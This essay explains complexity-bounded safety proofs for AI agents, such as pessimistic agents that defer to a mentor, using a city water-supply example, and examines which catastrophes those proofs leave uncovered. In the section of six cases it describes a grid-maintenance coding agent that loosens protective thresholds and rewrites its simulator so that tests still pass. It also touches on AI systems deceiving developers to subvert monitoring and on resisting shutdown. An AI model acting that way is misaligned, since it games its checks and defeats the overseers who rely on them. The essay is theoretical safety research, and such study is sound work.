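# Catastrophes that are hard to describe simply and the limits of complexity-bounded safety proofs

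## Histories, predicates and what a safety proof promises

A safety proof for an AI agent is a mathematical argument that the agent, under stated assumptions, will never do certain things. The usual method is to write down what must not happen and then show that the system respects that condition. Since 2020, a small body of theoretical work has tried to prove theorems that cover every event with a short enough formal description, including events that nobody has written down or even thought of. The agents in these theorems are idealisations that would take far too much computation to run, and some are impossible to compute. But the theorems specify exactly what such an agent will not do, so we can ask exactly which catastrophes are left if a proof rules out every one with a description of at most k bits.

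Two candidates often come up, slow manipulation and gradual disempowerment. Slow manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, aims or reliance that builds up over many exchanges, each harmless by itself. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Both seem hard to specify with a short program. But a harm can also fall outside a complexity-bounded safety proof for reasons unrelated to complexity. People may have caused the same thing before, no single agent may cause it, or it may show only in comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Distinguishing these cases requires some definitions.

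### The agent and its record

An agent that runs a city's water supply might take one action an hour, such as opening a valve or changing the chlorine dose. After each action it receives an observation, consisting of pressure, chlorine and reservoir readings, and a reward, a number that scores how things are going. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards up to a given moment. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history, possibly with some randomness.

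The rule may use the whole record, not just the latest readings. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow this because a complex environment hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, and a valve setting that was safe last spring may not be safe now.

An event, or predicate, is a yes-or-no test on histories. Here are two for the water agent:

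```
event UNTREATED(history):
    if the last action opens the bypass valve
       and the latest chlorine reading is below 0.2:
        return yes
    return no

event DRY_DISTRICT(history):
    for each district in the city:
        if its last 24 pressure readings are all below 1.5:
            return yes
    return no
```

The event happens when the test first returns yes, and until then it is unprecedented. In Cohen and Hutter's definition, the record under test ends with an action, before the world has responded to it. UNTREATED tests the action the agent has just taken. DRY_DISTRICT tests readings, so it returns yes only at the first action after the twenty-fourth low reading, whatever that action is. By then the district has already gone a day without proper pressure. A promise that the agent will never trigger UNTREATED therefore keeps the valve shut, but a promise that it will never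 trigger DRY_DISTRICT guarantees only that somebody else will be in control when the test returns yes. Ruling out the dry day itself requires an event about the earlier action that leads to it, which is a harder test to write.

### Which tests count, and how long they are

Both tests always finish with an answer. An event is decidable if it has such a test, meaning a program that can read any history and halt with the correct yes or no.

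Many events are not decidable. Suppose the agent can upload new control software to a pumping station, and take the event "the uploaded program would open the bypass valve for some possible set of readings". No program can decide this for every upload. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which every non-trivial property of the behaviour of programs is undecidable (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). A program that decided such a property could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no program can do. A bounded version of the event, such as the software opening the valve within a million steps on any of last year's readings, is decidable because the software can be run on those readings and checked. The theorems apply only to decidable events, so they don't cover the unbounded harm at any k, and anyone worried about it has to use a bounded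 version instead.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) measures the complexity of an event E by K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that decides it. If no program does, K(E) is infinite. This measure applies Kolmogorov complexity to tests. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently introduced Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s for strings of symbols.

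There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so a limit of k = 20 covers at most about two million events, and each added bit roughly doubles that maximum. There are 2^1024 different events on ten-bit histories, because each event is a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries. Fewer than one in a thousand of those events has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table, so almost all of them are complex. It is unclear how much this should worry anyone, because the catastrophes people care about are hardly a random sample of all events.

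Writing a test gives only an upper limit on K(E). Someone who writes DRY_DISTRICT in 400 bits has shown that its complexity is at most 400, and a better programmer may get it down to 300. Proving that no shorter program exists is harder, because no program computes K. Bédard proves this by contradiction. If some program did compute K, a second program could use it to search for the first string with complexity above a number B, and print that string. The second program needs about 2 log B bits to store B, plus a fixed overhead, so for large B it is much shorter than B bits. This is a contradiction, because a string with complexity above B cannot be printed by a program that short.

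Chaitin sharpened the result by showing that every formal theory of mathematics has a threshold, roughly the length of a program that lists the theory's theorems, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that threshold. Bédard suggests 5,000 bits as an illustrative figure for the complexity of standard set theory. The argument carries over to events, because a program could search for a proof that some test needs more bits than the threshold and then run that test. Anyone can therefore show that a given catastrophe lies inside the limit by writing a short enough test for it, but once k is large, nobody can prove that a given catastrophe lies outside.

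Changing the programming language can also change K(E), but by the invariance theorem the change is at most a constant that is the same for every event E. For example, putting a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of a Python program turns it into a LISP program. If the interpreter is c bits long, K(E) measured in LISP exceeds K(E) measured in Python by at most c bits. A similar constant bounds the difference in the other direction. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov expected the gap between reasonable languages to be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. On that view, the complexity of *War and Peace* hardly depends on the language used to measure it.

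Real interpreters support his claim if the language is minimal. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives a 124-bit interpreter for combinatory logic written in the lambda calculus, and a 210-bit interpreter for the lambda calculus written in itself. Both are minimal languages. By comparison, the paper gives 1,269 bits for an interpreter of the toy language Brainfuck written in Brainfuck, and 5,495 bits for the universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose spelled out in a book.

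A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible for a long novel, but UNTREATED may itself take only a few hundred bits, so the constant is as large as the complexity being measured. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on complexity measures for short sequences, gives the extreme case, which is that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. The same is true of events. A designer could add a single instruction to the language that means "untreated water enters the mains" and reduce the complexity of this event to a few bits. That may be sensible, but a designer who does it for one harm after another is back to writing the list that the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. An unlucky choice of language can also push a familiar harm past the limit, so "at most k bits" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the language.

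### Weighing worlds by their length

Description length enters the proofs through the agent's beliefs. The water agent does not know how the pipe network behaves, so it works with many world-models at once. A world-model is a program that takes in actions and produces observations and rewards, perhaps with some randomness. Each world-model has a starting weight before any evidence comes in, and together these weights form the prior. The universal prior gives a world-model of length ℓ bits a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so a 110-bit model starts with about 1/1,024 of the weight of a 100-bit model.

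This is like a computer reading coin tosses as its program, where a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). To keep the weights from adding up to more than one, no program may be the beginning of another. Solomonoff's original sum lacked this condition and, as Bédard shows, was infinite. With the condition, the scheme works as a numerical version of Occam's razor, and *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* motivates it on the grounds that the prior should fall as a model's complexity rises. The agent starts with these weights and updates them by Bayes' rule.

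For any model of the water network and any event E, there is a second model that copies the first until E happens and from then on gives the lowest possible reward. Its program is the first program plus a test for E, so it is about K(E) bits longer, and its weight is about 2^(−K(E)) times that of the first. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so experience cannot change the ratio of their weights. An agent that takes such models seriously therefore always has a reason to avoid unprecedented events, and the reason is stronger for simpler events.

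Leike and Hutter (2015) had earlier used the same device in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show how badly things can go for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a bounded number of mistakes, but they proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, such as "leave every valve as it is", some version of the universal prior puts a great deal of weight on a world that gives no further reward after the first departure from that policy. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold from doing so, and therefore never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. The safety proofs depend on a milder form of the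 same timidity, so in them the choice of language affects what the agent does as well as how long the descriptions are.

### Two kinds of proof

A proof of the first kind starts from a safety specification, a written formal condition that the system must satisfy. For the water agent it might be "the bypass valve is never open while chlorine is below 0.2", and engineers would then prove, from a model of the pumps and pipes, that the controller cannot violate it. The specification can be any length, and it applies regardless of what anyone has done before. However, it doesn't cover dangers that the engineers left out. A condition about chlorine and one valve does not rule out the agent contaminating a reservoir with something the chlorine sensor does not register. Cohen and Hutter start from this problem. They say designers could hard-code an agent to avoid all bad outcomes if they had a definition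 of them, but they see no hope of writing one for a sufficiently complex environment.

The second kind is the complexity-bounded guarantee. Schematically:

> For every event E with K(E) ≤ k, the agent is not the first to cause E.

E ranges over all tests up to the limit, so designers do not supply it. The guarantee covers UNTREATED, and also contamination of the reservoir if that has a short enough test, even if nobody wrote the tests down. The limit can be on something other than length. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the description length for their Golden Handcuffs agent. For their pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter bound the time and memory that the test needs to run, and their guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

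The formula does not distinguish bad events from good ones. The first month in which the city loses less than two per cent of its water to leaks is also an unprecedented event with a short description, so the agent must not be the first to cause it. Ebtekar and Cohen accept as a limitation that the agent will not reach outcomes that take more skill than its human or AI supervisors have. The promise also fails to cover harmful events that have happened before. If the record contains a flood year in which the utility deliberately pumped untreated water, UNTREATED has a precedent, and the schematic promise no longer applies to it.

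### The mentor

If the agent may never be first, a mentor has to be. The mentor is a trusted human or policy that the agent hands control to when it is unsure. In the water example, the mentor could be the engineer on duty. Cohen and Hutter assume one mentor, while Ebtekar and Cohen allow several, some of which may be trusted AI policies. In both constructions, the mentor acts less and less often over time, and the agent learns to collect at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

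With the mentor in place, the promise is that an event within the limit will never happen unless a mentor's action triggers it the first time.

This asks less of the engineer than ordinary supervision does. A supervisor who watches the agent and steps in has to recognise a developing disaster. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise a chain of actions that leads to critical failure, yet be very unlikely to take those actions unaided. The guarantee only requires the engineer to know a safe action when taking over. But the proof has no alternative if the engineer doesn't know one, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that more study is needed on whether mentors can meet this requirement when they inherit the past actions of other policies. An engineer who takes over with the reservoir half drained and one district already at its twenty-third low reading may have no action left that avoids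 DRY_DISTRICT.

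## What makes a catastrophe simple or complex to describe

A catastrophe E can be complex in at least four ways. K(E) may be large. The test for E may be short but take too long to run. E may be hard to describe from scratch but easy to describe for someone who already has a good model of the world. Or the harm may be easy to describe while the particular history that led to it is very detailed.

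A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. A table of a billion coin tosses is very long, but looking up an entry takes almost no time. A short program can run for longer than the universe has existed. In *Complexity of value*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a Turing machine with about 100 states that works out what humans value by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one of them produces a species like us. If the machine used two symbols, a plain listing of its rules would take about 1,800 bits, but nobody would have enough computing power to run it.

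A learned world-model can make a description much shorter. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to sending a friend a message, which can be shorter if she already has a similar text. Similarly, a program that recognises a person in a reservoir from raw camera pixels is long, but it needs only a line or two if it can call a vision model that already recognises people and water. Shen proves that any fixed piece of background knowledge saves at most a constant number of bits. But the constant can be about as large as the background knowledge itself, and a neural network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. If the complexity limit k is fixed, that constant can determine whether an event falls within it.

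The amount of information in a history is different from the complexity of a test that recognises it. A year of readings from a noisy pipe network may contain billions of bits, nearly all of them sensor noise. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* divides the information in an object into useful regularity and accidental detail. A test doesn't have to reproduce either kind to recognise the history.

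Any two of the four measures disagree in at least one row of this table:

| Event | Program length | Running time | Length given a world-model | Information in a history that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A district has had low pressure for 24 hours | short | short | short | large if the sensors are noisy |
| The history has a "yes" in a table filled in by coin tosses | long | short | long | can be tiny |
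| The latest camera frame shows a person in the reservoir | long | short | short | large |
| A molecule-by-molecule simulation from the latest readings ends in a burst main | short | long | short | can be tiny |

Any world-model the test uses counts toward both Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on program length and Cohen and Hutter's limit on running time and memory. However, the test receives the whole history, which may include thousands of labelled photographs. A short program could train a classifier on those photographs and apply it to the latest frame, and K(E) would count only the training program. So a concept that nobody could write out by hand may still have a fairly short test. But the classifier will be inaccurate while the history contains few photographs. If it returns yes on a harmless frame, that frame becomes a precedent for the event, and the guarantee no longer covers the event.

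### A theorem about complex histories

Confusing the complexity of a test with the complexity of a history can make safety proofs look weaker than they are. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no formal verifier can certify all compliant behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. Hasan encodes the input, the system's output and the policy as a string x, and P(x) means "the output satisfies the policy on this input". A verifier is a sound formal theory T whose proofs a program can list, and it certifies x if T proves P(x). Hasan also assumes that compliant behaviour is plentiful, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) strings of length m comply. Fewer than 2^(m−d) programs are shorter than m − d bits, so some compliant strings must have a complexity of at least m − d.

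His theorem is that, for all large enough n, T proves no statement of the form

> P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is Chaitin's argument again, with a search through T's proofs for a statement of this form.

Hasan's corollary, that T cannot certify all the compliant strings above any fixed complexity, doesn't follow from the theorem. Certifying x requires a proof of P(x), but the theorem only rules out proving P(x) and K(x) > n together. T cannot do that for any P, because it cannot prove K(x) > n on its own.

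Hasan's assumption can hold even when compliance is easy to prove. Suppose a string x complies if its first bit is 1. Half of all strings of each length comply, so the assumption holds with d = 1, and there are compliant strings of any complexity. We can still prove in ordinary arithmetic that each of them complies by reading its first bit. Compliance with any decidable policy is provable in the same way, because a record of running the check is a proof. For example, an auditor with a year of noisy pump readings can prove that the bypass valve never opened while chlorine was low without proving that the readings are complex, which she could not do.

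Some policies, such as "The uploaded control software will never open the valve, whatever the readings", do have compliant cases that have no proof of compliance. The obstacle is undecidability, which can affect even quite short software. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but for complex outputs this depends on proofs that his corollary would rule out. In any case, his K(x) measures the complexity of the history, and the policy that the history has to satisfy may be a one-line test. His result therefore puts no limit on a guarantee that covers every event with a small K(E).

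### Six cases

A test for whether server 14 has been switched off can read a log of heartbeats, the signals a running server sends every second, and return yes if the last sixty from that server are missing. Nearly all of the test program's bits specify the server's number, the count of sixty and the format of the log. An exception for planned maintenance makes the program slightly longer, because it must also check a calendar. A cut network cable also triggers the test, so strictly the event it defines is missing heartbeats rather than a server being switched off, but that event is still simple to describe.

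A grid blackout is nearly as simple to describe if the record already contains meter readings. The program adds up unserved demand and returns yes if it stays above half of total demand for an hour. It doesn't need the names of the substations because it can go through every row of the table. Exceptions for broken meters and planned outages take up most of the program's remaining length.

The dangerous step before a blackout is harder to test for than the blackout itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains a grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. Until the blackout,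 a test that counts outages shows the grid improving. A test for the loosening has to identify which numbers in the code protect the grid.

The third case is deaths above a threshold. In English it is one short sentence, "the agent causes more than 50 deaths", and the program looks short too:

```
event MASS_DEATHS(history):
    count = 0
    for each person in people(history):
        if died(person, history)
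           and caused_by_agent(person, history):
            count = count + 1
    return count > 50
```

The number 50 takes six bits, but the program isn't finished until somebody has written the three functions it calls. `people` needs something like a vision model or access to a population register to find people in raw observations. `died` needs death certificates or a way to tell a dead person from a sleeping one. `caused_by_agent` is the hardest to write, because it has to determine whether a patient who died after a water outage would have died that week anyway.

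Legal drafting has the same structure. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws, regulates the developers of large AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

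- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

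The thresholds take few bits to describe. A billion dollars takes 30 bits, and the law's threshold for covered models, more than 10^26 computing operations in training, is also just a number. An earlier draft, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, had 100 people where the final law has 50, a difference of one bit. The terms "materially contribute", "meaningful human oversight" and "single incident" take far more bits to describe, and lawyers and courts can apply them because they already share a great deal of background. "Single incident" also excludes some harms whatever their complexity. If a model contributes to one death a day in unrelated accidents, the total can pass 50 within two months without any single incident doing so.

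A simple description of loss of control over an AI is that a process is still running ten seconds after an operator sends a shutdown command. A program can check this by reading the command log and the list of running processes. Applying a fuller description requires determining who counts as an authorised operator, whether a delay counts as disobedience, and whether the system has copied itself to a machine that the record doesn't cover. SB 53 doesn't define "evading the control". It separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. To apply this exception, a program would have to determine why people had set up the situation.

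A program that identifies slow manipulation has to recognise the same person across months of conversation and estimate what that person believes and relies on, and how that has changed. Most of the program's bits probably encode exceptions, because teachers, therapists and friends also change people's beliefs over many exchanges, each harmless by itself. A good model of people would make the program much shorter. But the history may not show what the person would have believed without the agent, in which case a longer program doesn't help.

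Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the six to turn into a test. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe its permanent form as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way of regaining it. No test on a finite history can confirm this, because the loss must last for the whole future. A decidable event would have to be something like "no human institution has reversed an AI system's decision in twenty years". To test for that, the program would need to read employment figures, court rulings, elections and company records, and decide which institutions count as human and which reversals matter. Few agents would have all this information in their history. A crude version, such as a minimum share of national income going to wages, is short, but setting a threshold on gradual decline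 has its own problems.

These grades are rough and cover only the tests people can think of. There may be a short test for slow manipulation that no one has found.

### Why a short sentence can need a long program

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair whose mother is inside a burning building. He has a device that can bring about any outcome he can specify, but it doesn't accept English. He uses her photograph to select her body and asks for its distance from the centre of the building to increase. The gas main explodes and throws her body out. He could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. Each rule deals with one way out of the building, and the wish grows towards a lookup table of his judgments on every possible way out.

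"Get my mother out of the building" is enough to say to another person because the listener already knows what the speaker wants. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what somebody has to get an AI to want, and was never about what an AI could understand. A current language model can easily list what is wrong with the exploding building. This shows that the wish has a short description given such a model, but not that it has a short description without one.

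### Counting and complex values

Almost all events are complex, because there are far fewer short programs than events. The count for ten-bit histories applies to histories of any length, so the fraction of events whose descriptions can be shortened by more than c bits is below 2^(−c). *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* points out that, by the same count, at least half of all strings can be compressed by at most one bit, and at least three quarters by at most two.

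The "fraction" here is calculated by treating every table as equally likely, as if each entry were set by a coin toss. That assumption is fair in Shen's example, where someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the result, which almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits. But people pick out catastrophes by a recognisable feature they share, such as people dying or the lights going out, and a table filled in by coin tosses lacks such a feature. So the counting argument is no evidence that any given catastrophe is complex. It isn't evidence that one is simple either, since a recognisable feature can still take a billion bits to define.

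Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis concerns what people want rather than what they fear. Under the thesis, an AI would need a large amount of information in its goals to do right without looking at humans any further. Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An agent that cared only about happiness might fill the universe with brains set to maximum happiness and leave out freedom.

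Three claims together would establish the thesis: values contain many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and value is fragile, so that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. Yudkowsky supports the second claim partly with a counting argument. He argues that most 1,000-byte strings do not compress even to 990 bytes, so we should expect clever reductions of value to fail. That is true of random strings, but whether human values resemble one is the point in dispute. His better evidence is the record of failed reductions, such as Bentham's attempt to reduce everything to pleasure.

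Even if the thesis is true, a catastrophe can be simple to describe. The thesis does imply that the event "the future is not good enough" is complex, because its test is the test for a good future with the answer flipped, and flipping the answer adds almost no complexity. But a catastrophe is only a part of that event, and a part can be far simpler than the whole. Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Extinction removes nearly everything on Frankena's list, but a test for it only has to detect people and needs no theory of friendship or beauty.

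The fragility of value implies that some catastrophes are complex to describe. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that gets every aspect of a good life right except that there must be a conscious observer to live it. The result could look like a flourishing world on every sensor. A test that distinguishes it from a real one would have to define the conscious observer, which may be among the hardest parts of a good life to define. The complexity of our values therefore makes near-misses like this one complex to describe, without making cruder disasters any harder to describe.

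Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound that may seem to point the other way. They consider a very capable agent that maximises an objective, and calculate how much information about the designer's true preferences the objective must contain for the result to be safe. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V. Let q be a number slightly above what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective, and let p be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about that particular one. The objective must then contain at least

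> (1/p) × [V log(V/q) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − q))] bits.

The bracketed term grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The bound includes the factor 1/p because a safe outcome may be unreachable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. For a coding agent on a power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

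But a safe objective has to meet a harder requirement than a test for a forbidden event. The test only has to recognise that event, whereas the objective has to rank a safe option highest whatever the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues remark that a designer can usually patch an objective against any particular failure once somebody has identified it. However, there are too many failures to identify. A complexity-bounded guarantee partly addresses this problem because it covers all the short tests without anyone listing them.

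The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. The set of bad outcomes is then like a table filled in by coin tosses, which makes it complex by construction. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value, but the clusters are still independent of each other. Their result shows how complex a safe objective must be if bad outcomes have no pattern, but it doesn't establish whether real catastrophes have one.

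### Covering a complex harm with a simple event

An agent can be prevented from causing a harm even if the harm is too complex for the limit. This happens if there is a covering predicate, a simple predicate that returns yes on every history where the harm has happened. The event it describes then happens no later than the harm. So as long as that event is unprecedented, an agent that is not allowed to be the first to cause it cannot cause the harm either.

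A test for poison in a city's water would need a lot of chemistry if it had to recognise every toxin at every dangerous dose. Checking whether the agent has opened a dosing valve for something other than chlorine needs almost no chemistry, and it covers every poisoning by that route, including those with compounds that no chemist has yet made.

Now suppose the city decides to add fluoride, and the engineer opens the fluoride valve. The covering predicate has now happened, harmlessly, so it no longer protects anyone from the toxins. But "something other than chlorine or fluoride" is also an event, and if its description is short enough, the guarantee has covered it all along without anyone having to write it down. Still, each harmless precedent adds another exception to the shortest cover that is still unprecedented. If the exceptions follow a rule, such as a published list of approved additives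 that the agent can read in its history, they may add very little to the cover's length. If they don't, the cover gets longer with each one until it passes k.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound that weakens a little more slowly, because it also applies to early repeats. If the limit exceeds the length of the event's description by ten bits, their agent cannot cause any of roughly the first 37 occurrences. For an event that happens every day, the bound covers about five weeks.

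A very broad cover is simple to describe but fails almost at once. "The agent has sent a message to a person" covers every possible case of slow manipulation by message. But if the agent's job is to give advice, a mentor has to send the first message, probably on the first morning, and the cover then stops protecting anyone. "The agent has sent one person more than a hundred messages in a week" fails the first time a busy week requires that many. Proposals to rule out catastrophe with a short set of rules need covers that survive normal use, which are hard to find for an adviser because its normal use and the harm consist of the same kind of message.

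## Proofs that cover every event checkable within a time limit

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 theorem covers only events that can be tested for within set limits on time and memory. Their pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result it still considers plausible. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how much of its belief counts as plausible. The closer β is to 1, the more reluctant the agent is to cause anything unprecedented.

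### How the agent chooses an action

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. For every policy, it calculates the expected future reward in each of these models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. The lowest of these figures is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

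Suppose the water agent has to raise the pressure before the morning peak:

| World-model | Weight | Value of a quick rise | Value of a slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipes are sound | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| An old main cracks under a sudden surge | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The whole network is about to fail, whatever the agent does | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Other models share the remaining 0.01. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the sound pipes and the old main, whose weights add up to 0.96. The pessimistic value is 0.2 for the quick rise and 0.7 for the slow one, so the agent raises the pressure slowly. An agent that averaged over all the models would choose the quick rise, which averages about 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the slow one. If β is 0.98, the agent also considers the failing network, and every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.

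The agent also decides whether to let its mentor, the engineer, act. It draws one world-model at random according to the weights. It also draws a mentor-model, which is a hypothesis about how the engineer behaves, and calculates the reward that such an engineer would collect in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the engineer takes the next action. For example, if the engineer's reward is 0.85, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.7 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the engineer has a 7.5 per cent chance of taking over. The engineer also takes over whenever the agent's best pessimistic value is exactly 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

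A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it relies on the mentor to show it what else works. As observations accumulate, the models that stay in the set come to accurately predict the results of the actions the agent actually takes. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor. The result holds only in the limit, and Ebtekar and Cohen point out that it gives no rate at which the agent catches up.

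### A twin that experience cannot refute

The safety proof uses the same kind of copied world-model that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. Let μ be the true world and E an event that has never happened, such as UNTREATED. The copy, μ_E, is identical to μ except that it gives zero reward forever once E has happened. Ten years of readings without E don't change the ratio between the weights of μ and μ_E. If E happens and the agent then receives a positive reward, the weight of μ_E drops to zero.

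Suppose the twin is in the set of models the agent considers. Any policy whose next action triggers E is worth 0 in the twin, so its pessimistic value is also 0, the lowest possible value. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that policy. Otherwise, the zero condition applies and the engineer acts. In both cases, the agent doesn't trigger E.

This works even if the agent considers the twin unlikely. In the pressure example, a model with six per cent of the weight determined which of the two plans the agent chose, and a model with a billionth of the weight would have had as much influence if it had been in the set. Nobody has to write the twin down either, because the agent's class of models contains every world-model within a certain computing limit, including a twin for each event with a fast enough test.

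Cohen and Hutter draw two further conclusions. The first is that causing E probably doesn't help the agent achieve anything else. Opening the bypass valve might save a lot of pumping later, but in the twin those savings are worth nothing. The second comes from letting E be the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. If a program can check this quickly enough, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes such an action. However, a long series of permitted actions can still look quite unlike the mentor's.

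### Theorem 11 and its bound

The computing limits are functions of t, the number of steps so far. Let F be a set of time limits and G a set of memory limits. The agent's class contains every world-model for which some program can produce the first t observations and rewards in less than f(t) time and g(t) memory, for some f in F and g in G. The test for E may use as much memory as a world-model, but only f(t)/t time. The time limit is stricter because the twin has to run the test at every step, and t runs of f(t)/t each add up to f(t).

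If F consists of multiples of t², for example, the test may take some multiple of t, which is enough time to read the whole history once but not to compare every pair of readings. If F contains all polynomials, every polynomial-time test qualifies, because multiplying a polynomial by t gives another polynomial.

For every event E with a test inside these limits, Theorem 11 gives

> P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

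Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world, and c_E is the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ). Their product is w(μ_E), the prior weight of the twin. The chance of failure is therefore at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E), where 1 − β is the share of its belief that the agent may ignore.

Suppose the twin starts with a weight of 10^(−9) and the city accepts a one per cent chance of failure. Then β must be at least 1 − 10^(−11), or 0.99999999999. If β is only 0.999999999, the bound falls to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing about E.

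The factor of a hundred between 10^(−9) and 10^(−11) protects against a run of misleading readings, which can lower the true world's weight and the twin's weight with it. The models outside the set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so the twin is in the set as long as its own weight stays above 1 − β. Cohen and Hutter bound the risk of too large a fall with Doob's martingale inequality. The inverse of the true world's weight is like a share price in a fair market, because its expected value tomorrow is its value today. If such a price had more than a one per cent chance of ever reaching a hundred times its starting value, an investor could make money on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. So the chance that the true world's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one per cent, however long the agent runs.

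This one per cent doesn't grow with the number of events. The weights of all the twins fall together with the true world's weight, so if the twin with a prior weight of 10^(−9) stays in the set until its event happens, every twin that started with more weight does too. The same one per cent therefore covers all of their events jointly.

However, the prior weights add up to one, so at most a billion different twins can start with a weight of 10^(−9) or more. Infinitely many events have fast tests. Theorem 11 guarantees a suitable β for each of these events separately, but no single β makes the bound useful for all of them. A twin's weight also depends on the length of its event's test, which a limit on computing time does not control.

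Designers can raise the twin's weight by letting the engineer run the network for a while before the agent starts. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 10^(−7) and the twin a hundredth of that. If a year of the engineer's work without E raises the true world's weight to 0.1, the twin's weight rises to 0.001, and 1 − β only has to be 10^(−5). Cohen and Hutter therefore consider the factor w(μ) less of a problem than it looks. But the twin's weight stays at a hundredth of the true world's until E happens, so more data before then can't raise it above 0.01. Ebtekar and Cohen's later bound does not depend on the complexity of the true world.

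### What the proof takes for granted

The true world has to be in the agent's class of models. If that world contains a process that takes longer to simulate than F allows, the class may include neither the true world nor its twins, and the argument fails at its first step. This could easily happen with tight limits, because the real world contains other computers, including the one that runs the agent. Looser limits make the assumption more likely to hold but increase the amount of computation the agent needs.

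Theorem 11 does not assume that the mentor is careful. But concluding that a catastrophe will probably never happen requires trusting that neither the mentor nor anything outside the agent's control will cause one. The performance proofs require true rewards to stay above some small positive number, so that the zero condition applies only finitely often. If designers got this wrong, the agent might hand control to the mentor far too often, but the safety result would still hold.

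Nobody can run the agent as defined, because even computing its exact beliefs requires an infinite sum. Cohen and Hutter therefore give an approximate algorithm that checks every possible future up to some horizon. Suppose there are ten possible actions and a hundred possible combinations of observation and reward. If each step counts for one per cent less than the last and the plan has to be within 0.01 of the best, the horizon is 459 steps, and the algorithm has to check 10^1377 futures for each world-model in its set. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only with a very simple model class, and hope that approximations will keep its properties.

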